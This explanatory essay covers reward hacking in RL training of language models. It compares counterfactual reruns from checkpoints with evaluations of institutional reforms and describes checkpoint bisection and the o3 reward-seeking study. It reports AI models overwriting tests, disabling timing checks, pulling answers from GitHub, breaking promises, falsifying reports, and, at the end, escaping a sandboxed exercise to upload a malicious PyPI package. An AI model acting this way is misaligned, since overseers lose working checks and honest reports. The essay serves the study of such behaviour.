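# Rerunning training and comparing checkpoints to correct reward gaming in AI models

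## How models learn to game rewards, and what can be saved and repeated

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its behaviour. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, first acquires general abilities by learning to predict text (pretraining). Developers then set it tasks, score its attempts automatically and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can sometimes score highly without doing the task. Earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward gaming or, in most papers, reward hacking. The term applies whatever the model's motive. NIST, the US standards agency, treats cheating in AI evaluations similarly, saying that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement, whatever the model intended.

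Institutions have long had the same problem. Campbell's law, formulated by the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more a number is used to make decisions about society, the more pressure people will face to falsify it, and the more it will distort the work it measures. For instance, contractors whom schools paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to that test. Training is comparable because the reward alone determines which behaviour the next update strengthens. Unlike a school, a developer can save a copy of the model and train it again from that point.

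### The training loop

In an invented example, a model must write a program that packs a list of parcels into as few vans as possible. It gets a description of the task, a folder to work in and a way to run code. A grader then runs the program together with twenty tests and gives a reward of 1 if the run ends without an error and 0 otherwise. The task, tools, files and grader together are called an environment. The grader is whatever scores an attempt and so sets the reward. Here it is a set of tests, but it can also be another program or a second model.

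This grader is faulty because it checks how the run ended but not whether the twenty tests ran. A program whose first line quits and reports success therefore gets the full reward without packing a parcel. An exploit is a way of getting reward without doing the task, and a patch is a change to the environment or grader that blocks it. Here, a patch could make the grader give reward only after all twenty tests have run and passed.

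Training on the task goes as follows. The model attempts it several times, say sixteen, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Each recorded attempt is a rollout. The grader scores all sixteen, and the training program compares each score with the rest of the group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, this comparison gives rollout *i* an advantage

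A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is its reward, r̄ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. After that the cycle begins again with other tasks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran 400 such steps on coding problems, with 16 tasks in each step and 16 rollouts per task.

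Suppose that in a group of sixteen rollouts, four solve the packing problem, eleven try and fail, and one quits early. The four solutions and the early exit each earn 1 and the failures earn 0, so the average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Each rollout that earns 1 gets an advantage of +1.48, and each failure gets −0.67. Training therefore reinforces the early exit as strongly as a correct solution. Quitting early also has a higher average advantage than honest work, which averages −0.10 over fifteen rollouts because eleven of them fail.

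The effect is stronger on hard tasks. If all fifteen honest attempts fail, the exit's advantage rises to +3.87. If all sixteen rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains. An exploit may therefore provide the only training signal on a task beyond the model's ability. Experiments by Wong and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems with a loophole in the grader. When the model's initial success rate on the problems was 20%, all ten runs ended in gaming. On an easier set, where the initial rate was 49%, six of ten did, and the gaming began about 70 steps later on average.

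The ten runs in each set differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, which here were mainly the order of the training problems. The same model, trained on the same easier problems with the same loophole, learned to game the reward under six of the ten seeds.

### How a rare exploit grows

If 1% of rollouts on the packing task quit early at the start of training, only about one group in seven contains an early exit. We can follow what happens next with a simple rule from Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. Each strategy has a numerical preference, and a higher preference means a higher probability. Each training step changes the preference in proportion to the strategy's advantage (here just its reward minus the average reward) multiplied by its probability of turning up in a rollout.

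Say that honest work succeeds 30% of the time and the exit always, and let *p* be the share of rollouts that quit early. The average reward is 0.3 + 0.7p. The exit's advantage is 0.7(1 − p) and that of honest work is −0.7p. Multiplying each by its probability gives +0.7p(1 − p) and −0.7p(1 − p), so the gap between the two preferences widens at each step by 1.4p(1 − p) times the step size. That gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With a step size that makes the factor in front equal to 1, the numbers run like this:

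| Training step (approx.) | Rollouts that quit early | Average reward | Rollouts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.31 | 29% |
| 95 | 10% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 110 | 50% | 0.65 | 15% |
| 120 | 90% | 0.93 | 3% |

Little changes for fifty steps because the exploit rarely appears and so rarely earns reward. Then each success makes the next more likely, and the exploit dominates within about thirty steps. Average reward triples while real solutions fall to a tenth. A developer who watches only the reward would see excellent progress, so developers also use a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected gaming in rollouts.

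The toy calculation holds honest skill fixed and includes only two strategies, and Geodesic warns that such toy models prove nothing about language models. Still, the calculated curve looks much like one from real training. In Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier version of the coding experiment, the model could define its own run_tests() function in its answer, replacing the one the grader used to check it. Before training, Qwen3-4B did this or attempted it in 0.09% of answers, which is about one instance every four or five steps at 256 rollouts per step. The model found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it gamed about 79% of problems in a separate test, and in a further 14% it gave a correct answer but overwrote the tests anyway. Models trained the same way but without the loophole gamed about 0%.

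A behavior that is rare at the start of training may never be learned, but no fixed frequency makes an exploit safe to ignore. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time began to do so much more often after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Yet the test-overwriting exploit began far below 0.5% and still spread. What a model learns also depends on luck in the early rollouts and on the length of training. In one of Geodesic's simulations, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and the hack always succeeds. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the simulated model learns honest work first, then switches to the hack if training continues long enough.

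Reward gaming also occurs in the training of models that companies release. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one case. The training tasks came from real software projects, whose later history on GitHub can contain the correct fix. The team had removed the known routes to that history from the environments, but late in training the model began to retrieve the answers by reconnecting projects to GitHub or downloading them again. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a network tool. When they read through rollouts afterwards, they found the behaviour effectively gone.

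The other case comes from METR, an outside evaluator. In 2025 its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described what OpenAI's model o3 did when asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the part of the system that would have shown the true running time. METR's scores do not feed back into the model, so the researchers treat such behaviour as evidence of what o3 learned in training, where scores do affect the model.

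### Opportunity and propensity

To game a task, a model needs an open exploit and must use it. Propensity is how often a model games when an exploit is open. Patching an exploit removes the opportunity but does not directly change propensity, because the patch leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A model can try to game a task even when there is nothing to exploit. In many runs of one programming task, o3 wrote code to read the answers from its environment, although the environment contained none. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training, but acknowledged that the label is debatable when there are no answers to find. When Wong and colleagues evaluate a trained model, they rename the test function, choosing from eleven names that never occurred in training, so that they don't mistake one memorised line for a general tendency.

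A model's tendency to game rewards can also carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in one environment with a known exploit, then measured gaming on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B's rate of gaming on HumanEval rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after it. Once the model had learned the behaviour, patching the original environment would not change the 17% rate.

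Part of the explanation lies in how crude the update is. GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, as *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out, so training strengthens whatever else a successful rollout contains along with the part that earned the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this into a formula. For any trait that one can read off a rollout, the change in its average level over one step is

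ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the trait's score in a rollout and ω the factor by which the step multiplies that rollout's probability. The trait spreads if it tends to occur in rollouts that the update favours, whether or not the reward has anything to do with it. In their main test a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and only correct answers earned reward. Where the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. By the same route a habit of looking for the grader's files before starting work could spread with the exploits it uncovers, and it would still be there after a developer had closed each of them.

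Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2026. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that models in training had exploited an internal software system for more than two months before the company noticed in early July. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to use the same system.

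Further training after a patch reduces a propensity, but slowly. Suppose the developer of the packing task fixes the grader at step 110, when half the rollouts quit early, so that an early exit now earns 0. By the same rule as before, the share of early exits falls to 10% in about 30 steps. It takes about 130 steps to reach 2% and about 250 to return to the original 1%, more than twice as long as the exploit took to reach one half. The decline slows because, as early exits become rarer, there are fewer for the grader to penalize. If the developer deletes the faulty task instead of fixing it, nothing under this rule pushes the share down.

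### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Developers make checkpoints mainly to protect against breakdowns. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used some 16,000 processors for 54 days and had a failure every 2.8 hours. The paper also lists investigating undesirable turns in training as a use of checkpoints.

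The weights are the smaller part of a full checkpoint. The optimiser, the procedure that turns each round of scores into changes in the weights, keeps a running record of recent changes for every weight, and without that record training would not continue as before. For a model with 7 billion weights, Maurya and colleagues measured 13 gigabytes of weights and 82 gigabytes of optimiser state. A full checkpoint also includes the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generators and the settings of the run. Using the model requires only the weights. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a guide to the programming library PyTorch, explains what else is needed to resume training.

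With everything restored, a repeat can be almost exact. *SOLAR* (2026) describes a pretraining experiment in which researchers deliberately disrupted a run, went back to a checkpoint and continued. The new run matched an undisturbed one to within three parts in ten million and drew identical training samples. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat this closely because the model produces its own training data. One different token can change a rollout's reward, and therefore the update and all later rollouts. The environments are also separate software that developers change as they fix problems, so repeating a run requires the version of each task and grader used in the original run.

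Developers can use a checkpoint in three ways. They can inspect it without changing the model, by giving it tasks with an open exploit and counting how often it games them. They can resume training from it, which is called a rollback if they discard the later training. Or they can branch two runs from it, one with the patched grader and one with the old grader as a control. The patched branch is a counterfactual rerun, a repeat of training with one deliberate change. Both branches start with whatever the model had learned by that point. In the packing example, the model exits early 2% of the time at the start of a branch from step 50, and half the time at the start of a branch from step 110.

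A developer can also restart the whole run, going back to the model as it was before any reinforcement learning and repeating every step. The new run then starts without the gaming the old one learned, but also without its useful learning. *Steering RL Training* compared models with and without the loophole this way, which was practical because each run took about three hours on four processors. Two full runs have more time to diverge by chance than two branches from a late checkpoint, so the developer has to repeat them with other random seeds to distinguish chance differences from the effect of the patch.

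## What a training rerun can test that an institutional reform cannot

A developer who claims that a patch reduced gaming is comparing how often the model games after training with the patch to how often it would have gamed after the same training without it. An ordinary run includes only the training with the patch, so the developer can't measure the second rate. Anyone who reforms a school or a police force has the same difficulty, which statisticians formalized long before language models existed.

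### The missing outcome

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the standard notation, which he credits mainly to his fellow statistician Donald Rubin. Let *u* be a unit, meaning whatever a treatment acts on, such as a pupil or a school. Let *t* be the treatment, *c* the alternative to it (the control) and *Y* the outcome. Then Y_t(u) is the outcome for unit *u* under the treatment, Y_c(u) is the outcome for the same unit under the control, and the effect of the treatment on that unit is

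Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Holland gives the example of a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. The same child cannot also have spent that year on the standard programme, so one of the two scores is always missing. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He also defines every effect relative to a stated alternative. A patch has one effect compared with leaving the old grader in place, and may have a different one compared with deleting the task.

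One way around the problem is to assume that something we can observe stands in for the missing outcome. If I press a light switch and the light comes on, I assume the room would still be dark had I not pressed it, because it was dark a second ago. Holland points out that this reasoning assumes that the outcome under the control does not depend on when we measure it, and that going through the control first has no lasting effect on the unit. In a laboratory, scientists may instead prepare two samples so carefully that they treat them as interchangeable. None of these assumptions suits teachers who have had years to learn how a target works.

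The other way is to give up on the single unit and estimate an average over many:

T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

E stands for the average over all the units. If treatment is assigned at random, the average among the treated units estimates the first term and the average among the untreated units estimates the second. But *T* is an average, and Holland points out that when the effect varies a lot between units, *T* may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, however carefully they estimate it.

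Let *u* be the full checkpoint from step 50 of the invented parcel-packing run, when 2% of rollouts quit early to collect the reward. The treatment is continued training with the patched grader, the control is continued training with the old one, and *Y* is the share of rollouts that quit early at about step 110. The developer copies the checkpoint and runs both branches. Under the simple learning rule used earlier, *Y* reaches about 50% in the control branch and about 1.3% in the patched branch, so the patch reduces it by about 49 percentage points. The two copies start out identical in every saved number, a match that laboratory scientists can only approximate, and running one does not affect the other.

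A school can observe only what happened after a reform, so it can't measure what the reform prevented. If the developer had run only the patched branch, it would have had the same problem. It would have seen early exits fall from 2% to 1.3% and estimated the patch's benefit at 0.7 percentage points. The control run shows that nearly all of the benefit came from preventing an increase in early exits.

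### Campbell's case for experiments

Donald Campbell, who formulated the law about corrupted indicators, also spent years on ways to measure the missing outcome. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he urged governments to test social programmes, find out whether they worked, and keep, change or drop them accordingly. He thought most programmes ended without an interpretable evaluation.

Campbell's main example is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, which Governor Abraham Ribicoff began after the state had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955. Deaths fell by 12.3% to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff announced that the unusually severe enforcement had saved 40 lives. Campbell, who analysed the figures with the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, thought this comparison was weak. Deaths had changed by similar amounts in years without a crackdown. Ribicoff had also probably acted because 1955 was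 so bad, and the year after an extreme one tends to be closer to normal whatever anyone does. So Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with four similar states, which shared its weather and its improvements in car safety. Deaths fell there too in 1956, but Connecticut's rate dropped faster over the following three years, and they concluded that the crackdown had had some effect. It is hard to be more exact when the evidence for what would have happened in Connecticut without the crackdown comes from other states.

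A reform can also change how results are measured. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, the number of recorded petty thefts rose sharply because the police had begun to record complaints they used to leave out. Patching a grader similarly changes how reward is measured. If the developer in the packing example patches the grader at step 110, average reward falls at once from 0.65 to 0.15, although the model has not become worse at packing. The rewards in the two branches are therefore not comparable, and the developer has to give both the same separate test.

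Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), which lists it among many obstacles to evaluating reforms and calls for far more random assignment. Its model is a New Jersey experiment that paid income support to about 600 poor working families for three years and compared them with 600 who got none. The support did not reduce how much people worked, but the families knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs. By the end, 25.3% of the control families had dropped out, against 6.5% of the best-paid group, so the randomly assigned groups were no longer comparable. A training rerun avoids this last problem because it has no families who can drop out.

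### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial of the sort of target that worried Campbell. A Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100, and the researchers compared them with the other 50. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary and depended on the school's average mark in the district exams. The charity gave very low marks to pupils who missed an exam, so that teachers would gain nothing by keeping weak pupils away.

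The programme ran in 1998 and 1999. By the second year, the prize schools differed from the others as follows (SD is the standard deviation of pupils' scores in the comparison schools):

| Outcome | Difference in prize schools | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 SD | Yes |
| Pupils sitting the district exams | +7.0 percentage points | Yes |
| Marks in the district exams | +0.14 SD | Weak evidence |
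| Marks in separate exams with no prize attached | −0.02 SD | No |
| Extra test-preparation sessions, as headmasters reported them | +7.4 percentage points | Yes |
| Teachers present at unannounced visits | +0.2 percentage points | No |

About two thirds of the gain on the formula came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exams. Pupils in the prize schools also did better on multiple-choice questions relative to fill-in questions, which fits with coaching them never to leave a blank. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they were setting more homework, but their pupils' reports showed no difference from the other schools.

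Because the schools were chosen at random, these differences estimate *T*, the average effect of offering the prizes. The estimates are less precise than the table may suggest. The estimated effect is larger on the district exams than on the separate exams, but that difference could be due to chance, and Glewwe and colleagues cannot rule out moderate gains in real learning. They also tested a single package, made up of these prizes, this formula, and a programme that everyone knew was temporary.

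How the gaming developed is even harder to establish. The effect on the formula grew from 0.13 SD in the first year to 0.22 SD in the second, and Glewwe and colleagues think that teachers were learning how the scheme worked. Some apparently had not realised until the first prize-giving that absent pupils counted against them. This explanation seems plausible to me, but testing it directly would mean repeating the second year with the same teachers, without what they had learned in the first.

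A year after the prizes ended, the difference on the formula had fallen to 0.03 SD, which could easily be due to chance. So the teachers had largely stopped doing what the prizes rewarded. To test whether they had also lost the propensity to do it, someone would have to offer prizes again and see whether these teachers took up the old methods faster than teachers who had never been in the scheme.

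### League tables in Wales and England

Governments usually bring in a reform for everyone at once, which leaves no untreated group. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, made use of a border instead. From 1992 the authorities published tables of secondary schools' exam results every year in both England and Wales. In July 2001 the Welsh government, which had recently gained power over education, stopped. England carried on, and pupils in both countries continued to take GCSEs, the exams at the end of compulsory schooling. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect as

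(Wales after − Wales before) − (England after − England before)

The study compared 193 Welsh schools with 193 English schools that had similar poverty, ethnic mix, spending and earlier results. Average GCSE points per pupil rose by 3.58 in Wales and 5.78 in England, a difference of −2.20. Adjusting for pupils' earlier attainment and for changes in the schools gives an estimate of −1.92, or roughly two grades per pupil. The share of pupils with at least five good passes was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The loss was largest in schools whose pupils had the weakest earlier results, and there was no clear effect in schools whose pupils had the strongest.

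This counts against reading Campbell's law to mean that a target does only harm. Newspaper tables ranked schools by the share of pupils with five good passes. If English schools had only been gaming that figure, we would expect a much larger gap there than in average points, which the tables did not publish. The two gaps were about the same size. Burgess and colleagues conclude that gaming is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though they cannot tell from their data what happened to the parts of education that exams leave out.

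The estimate depends on England being a fair guide to what would have happened in Wales if it had kept its tables. The researchers looked hard for other changes that could explain the result. The most troublesome was the introduction of new vocational qualifications, which counted towards the scores, in England in 2005 but in Wales only in 2007. The estimated effect is largest in 2006, at −3.88 points, and shrinks to −2.03 by 2008. Burgess and colleagues argue that vocational courses supplied too few of the points to explain the overall result, but allow that they may have contributed to its timing. Adding more schools would not rule out other causes specific to Wales, because the study covers only one decision and anything else that happened only in Wales after 2001 could have affected all of its schools together.

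We also can't learn from Wales after 2001 how schools behave if they have never had league tables, because Welsh schools had already had them for nine years. The Welsh government reversed the policy in 2011, partly because of publicity for these findings, according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*. This restored the pressure of public comparison but could not return schools to how they were in 1992.

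### What only a checkpoint allows

Institutions can assign a reform by lottery, compare neighbours, or withdraw a reform and watch what follows. They can also use what Campbell called staged innovation, where the places that receive a reform last serve as the comparison for those that receive it first. The strongest of these designs use other people to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the rest use the same people at another time, after experience has changed them. No institution can return the same people to the state they were in before they learned to game and have them go through the same period again under a different rule. Hiring new staff does not solve this, because they are different people and their colleagues can tell them how the target works.

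The questions an institution cannot test are mostly about its own history. A school board may want to know whether changing the test two years earlier would have prevented a habit of drilling for it. The board can look at others that acted sooner, but it cannot find out what would have happened with its own teachers. The developer in the packing example can answer this kind of question by comparing the branch patched at step 50 with one patched at step 110, when half the rollouts already quit early. The comparison shows how much harm the delay did in this particular model.

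The developer's answer is narrower, however. A pair of branches measures the effect on one checkpoint, which may not carry over to the next model, while a trial in 100 schools estimates an average across them, though that average may fit no single school. Applying the developer's result to another model requires assuming what Holland calls a constant effect, meaning that the treatment does the same for every unit. Holland suggests a partial check: estimate the effect separately in different groups and see whether it varies. It clearly did among the Welsh schools. There is reason to expect it to vary in training too, since closing Wong and colleagues' loophole would have prevented more gaming on the hard problems than on the easier ones.

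### Where the contrast weakens

Holland notes that pressing a light switch once would prove very little if the light had already been flickering on and off by itself. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since chance alone can decide whether a run ends in gaming. On Wong and colleagues' easier problems, six runs in ten ended in gaming. If a developer repeated one of those six from the start with a new seed and a useless patch, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no gaming, in which case the patch would look like a success unless there was a control run. The developer would then be repeating Ribicoff's mistake of acting after a bad result and crediting the action with the return to normal. Averaging each branch over several seeds guards against this, much as averaging over schools did in Kenya, but it uses repeats of one unit instead of different units.

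Even the earliest checkpoint may already have some tendency to game rewards. Qwen3-4B occasionally tried to overwrite the tests before any reinforcement learning on the task, and later models may start out doing so more often. Researchers publish detailed accounts of exploits, such as METR's report on o3, and these can end up in the text used to pretrain the next model. Returning to an old checkpoint avoids this because its pretraining is already over, whereas a new model is more like a new teacher who has heard from colleagues how the prizes work. A developer could remove such accounts from the text, but would also have to repeat the pretraining to measure the effect.

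Restoring a checkpoint doesn't erase what the developers have learned about the exploit, and they may rewrite other tasks while patching this one. Those rewrites can be good engineering, but they can also spoil the comparison because the two runs then differ in more than the patch.

A developer with a release date also has a reason to want the first patch to have worked, and its reviewers can dismiss a monitor's warnings. In 1969 Campbell wrote mock advice for "trapped administrators", officials whose position does not allow them to report a failure. He told them, for instance, to start a reform after the very worst year and to compare people who completed a training programme with those who dropped out. A developer who reruns only the worst run, or leaves out the reruns that went badly, is following the same advice. Campbell's serious proposal was that officials commit to solving a problem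 rather than to one solution, with a second policy ready in case the first fails, so that nobody's job depends on the result. Similarly, a team that has promised to reduce gaming can more easily accept that a patch did nothing than a team that has promised the patch itself.

Campbell also wanted others to check the work. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors paid by test gains were teaching the answers. Campbell recommended splitting large evaluations between independent teams, though he had seen that outsiders often lack the inside knowledge needed to understand a programme. Checkpoints would make such replication easier than it is in a school, because a second team could start from the same model and repeat both branches. That team would also need the environments and the training code. The developer owns these and the checkpoints, and decides whether anyone else may use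 them.

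## Finding when the gaming was learned by comparing checkpoints

To choose which checkpoint to restart training from, a developer needs to know when the model learned to game. The developer runs the saved checkpoints on the same set of tasks, which have an open exploit, and measures the share of rollouts that use it. Plotting these shares against the training step shows roughly when the gaming began. The developer then reads the rollouts and environments from the interval between the last clean checkpoint and the first affected one.

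Training rollouts are a poor substitute for a fixed test because the mix of tasks changes during training. If the faulty parcel-packing task were added only halfway through, gaming in the rollouts would jump at that point, even if the model had already learned to game from another task.

### Halving the interval

Suppose a run leaves 64 checkpoints. The developer knows that the starting model is clean and that checkpoint 64 games the test, so the first affected checkpoint could be any of the 64. Testing the one in the middle rules out half of them. Six such tests are enough, because 2⁶ = 64. If the gaming began at checkpoint 23, the search goes like this:

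| Checkpoint tested | Result | Where the first affected checkpoint must be |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Games | 1 to 32 |
| 16 | Clean | 17 to 32 |
| 24 | Games | 17 to 24 |
| 20 | Clean | 21 to 24 |
| 22 | Clean | 23 or 24 |
| 23 | Games | 23 |

The onset step depends on how much gaming a checkpoint must show to count as "affected". *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) puts the onset at the first step where at least half of the rollouts game the task. In the packing example that is step 110, but a threshold of 10% gives step 95 and a threshold of 2% gives step 50. A checkpoint from just before step 110 already games almost half the time, so a low threshold is more useful for choosing where to restart, though it requires more rollouts. If a checkpoint games 2% of the time, a test of 100 rollouts has a 13% chance of finding no gaming. With 300 rollouts, the chance is well below 1%. One wrong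 result sends the search into the wrong half and no later test corrects it, so the last two candidates are worth testing again with more rollouts.

When someone picks the onset of gaming by eye from a noisy curve, the result is hard for others to reproduce. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers planted known biases in a grader and used a rule to date the onset. They smoothed two signals: the gap between the biased reward and a clean one, and the amount of shortcut behaviour in high-scoring outputs. They then found the first step at which both signals passed their thresholds, repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance, and kept the step that came up most often. The onset varied widely with the type of bias, so a developer who has dated one exploit cannot assume that others appeared at the same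 time.

Halving also assumes that the gaming continues once it starts. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a case where it did not. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on coding problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their answers. For about the first ten steps, the models tried this in many rollouts and failed, because they wrote new tests that their own code could not pass. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, they went back to trying to solve the problems but seldom succeeded. They then returned to overwriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. The pattern held for both models under five seeds.

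If a developer had saved a checkpoint at each of the first 64 steps and counted attempts to overwrite the tests, halving the range repeatedly would have found gaming at step 32 but little at steps 16 and 24. The search would have ended near step 25 without checking any of the first ten steps. Counting successful exploits would also have led to step 25, but a developer interested in propensity needs to count failed attempts too. Testing the starting model would have given a warning, since the attempts began at the first step.

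Gaming can also disappear late in a run. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a training run at the UK AI Security Institute in which the model learned to game, collapsed to almost no reward and then learned to game again. If the last checkpoint falls in such a dip, neither the first nor the last checkpoint shows gaming, and the developer has no reason to search between them. A safer plan is to test every eighth checkpoint, then repeatedly halve the interval where gaming first appears. This takes eleven tests instead of six and can still miss gaming that starts and stops between two tested checkpoints.

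When a test takes little compute, it is simplest to run it on all 64 checkpoints. Halving is useful for tests that take a lot of compute, such as some tests of a model's motives that require training dozens of new models for each checkpoint.

### The grader gap in o3

One such test comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applied it to four checkpoints, from early to late, of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The test measured reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by what the model believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward gaming. A model may game its reward by skipping difficult tests out of narrow habit, without representing a grader, while a reward-seeker may behave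 well as long as it believes that good behaviour scores highly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, a summary for OpenAI's blog) gives a simple example. When a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt reveals a grader that rewards even numbers, the model answers 4.

When the grader rewards what the developers want, as it usually does, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares the developers' aims. To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They instilled each belief by training the model further on about 4,600 invented articles, memos and textbooks, because a capable model may disbelieve a claim stated in the prompt or recognise that it is being tested. The documents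 describe what the grader prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

A single belief turned out not to be enough. If a model learns that graders reward a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may only have inferred that users like the style too. So the researchers set the grader against another party and taught two copies of each checkpoint opposite versions of the conflict. Let *f* be a feature of the code, such as building a list in one compact expression (a comprehension), and ¬f its alternative, an explicit loop. Let *G* be the grader and *D* the other party. Then

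Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

The first term is how often the model writes comprehensions after learning that the grader prefers them and the other party prefers loops. The second is how often it writes them after learning the reverse. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference, negative if it follows the other party's, and zero if it ignores both.

A feature already present 98% of the time can rise by only two percentage points, however strongly the model follows its grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, so that changes near 0% and 100% are not understated.

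They used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, a fictional EU law. With three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, each checkpoint requires 36 newly trained models. Testing 64 checkpoints would take 2,304 models, while a six-step binary search would take 216.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those other parties, such as between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown as well. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but it was smaller and sometimes absent on two of the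 other main evaluations.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. These are the shares of rollouts in which it broke the promise:

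| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though that copy had also read that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

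Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please each of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems the gap favoured the right party every time. On the other three evaluations it favoured the right party for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned the same way. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to game coding tests. Averaged over the three other parties, the grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the gaming version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, which by Redwood's account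 had learned the gaming less thoroughly, the gap was 15 points in the gaming version and 2 in the original.

These checks make it likely that the method detects a real disposition and that the disposition grew during this run. The evidence covers one run of one model on mostly short programming tasks. It also doesn't show when the disposition began, because the early checkpoint already had a gap and there is no clean checkpoint to search from. Simply counting the transcripts in which the model reasoned openly about the grader or took actions aimed at it might have missed the growth. On another set of tests, these counts were almost the same for two checkpoints from the run, at 30% to 32% for open reasoning and 39% to 42% for actions.

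### Anthropic's search for biased reasoning

In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of a search that worked backwards from a known failure. Its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while insisting in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

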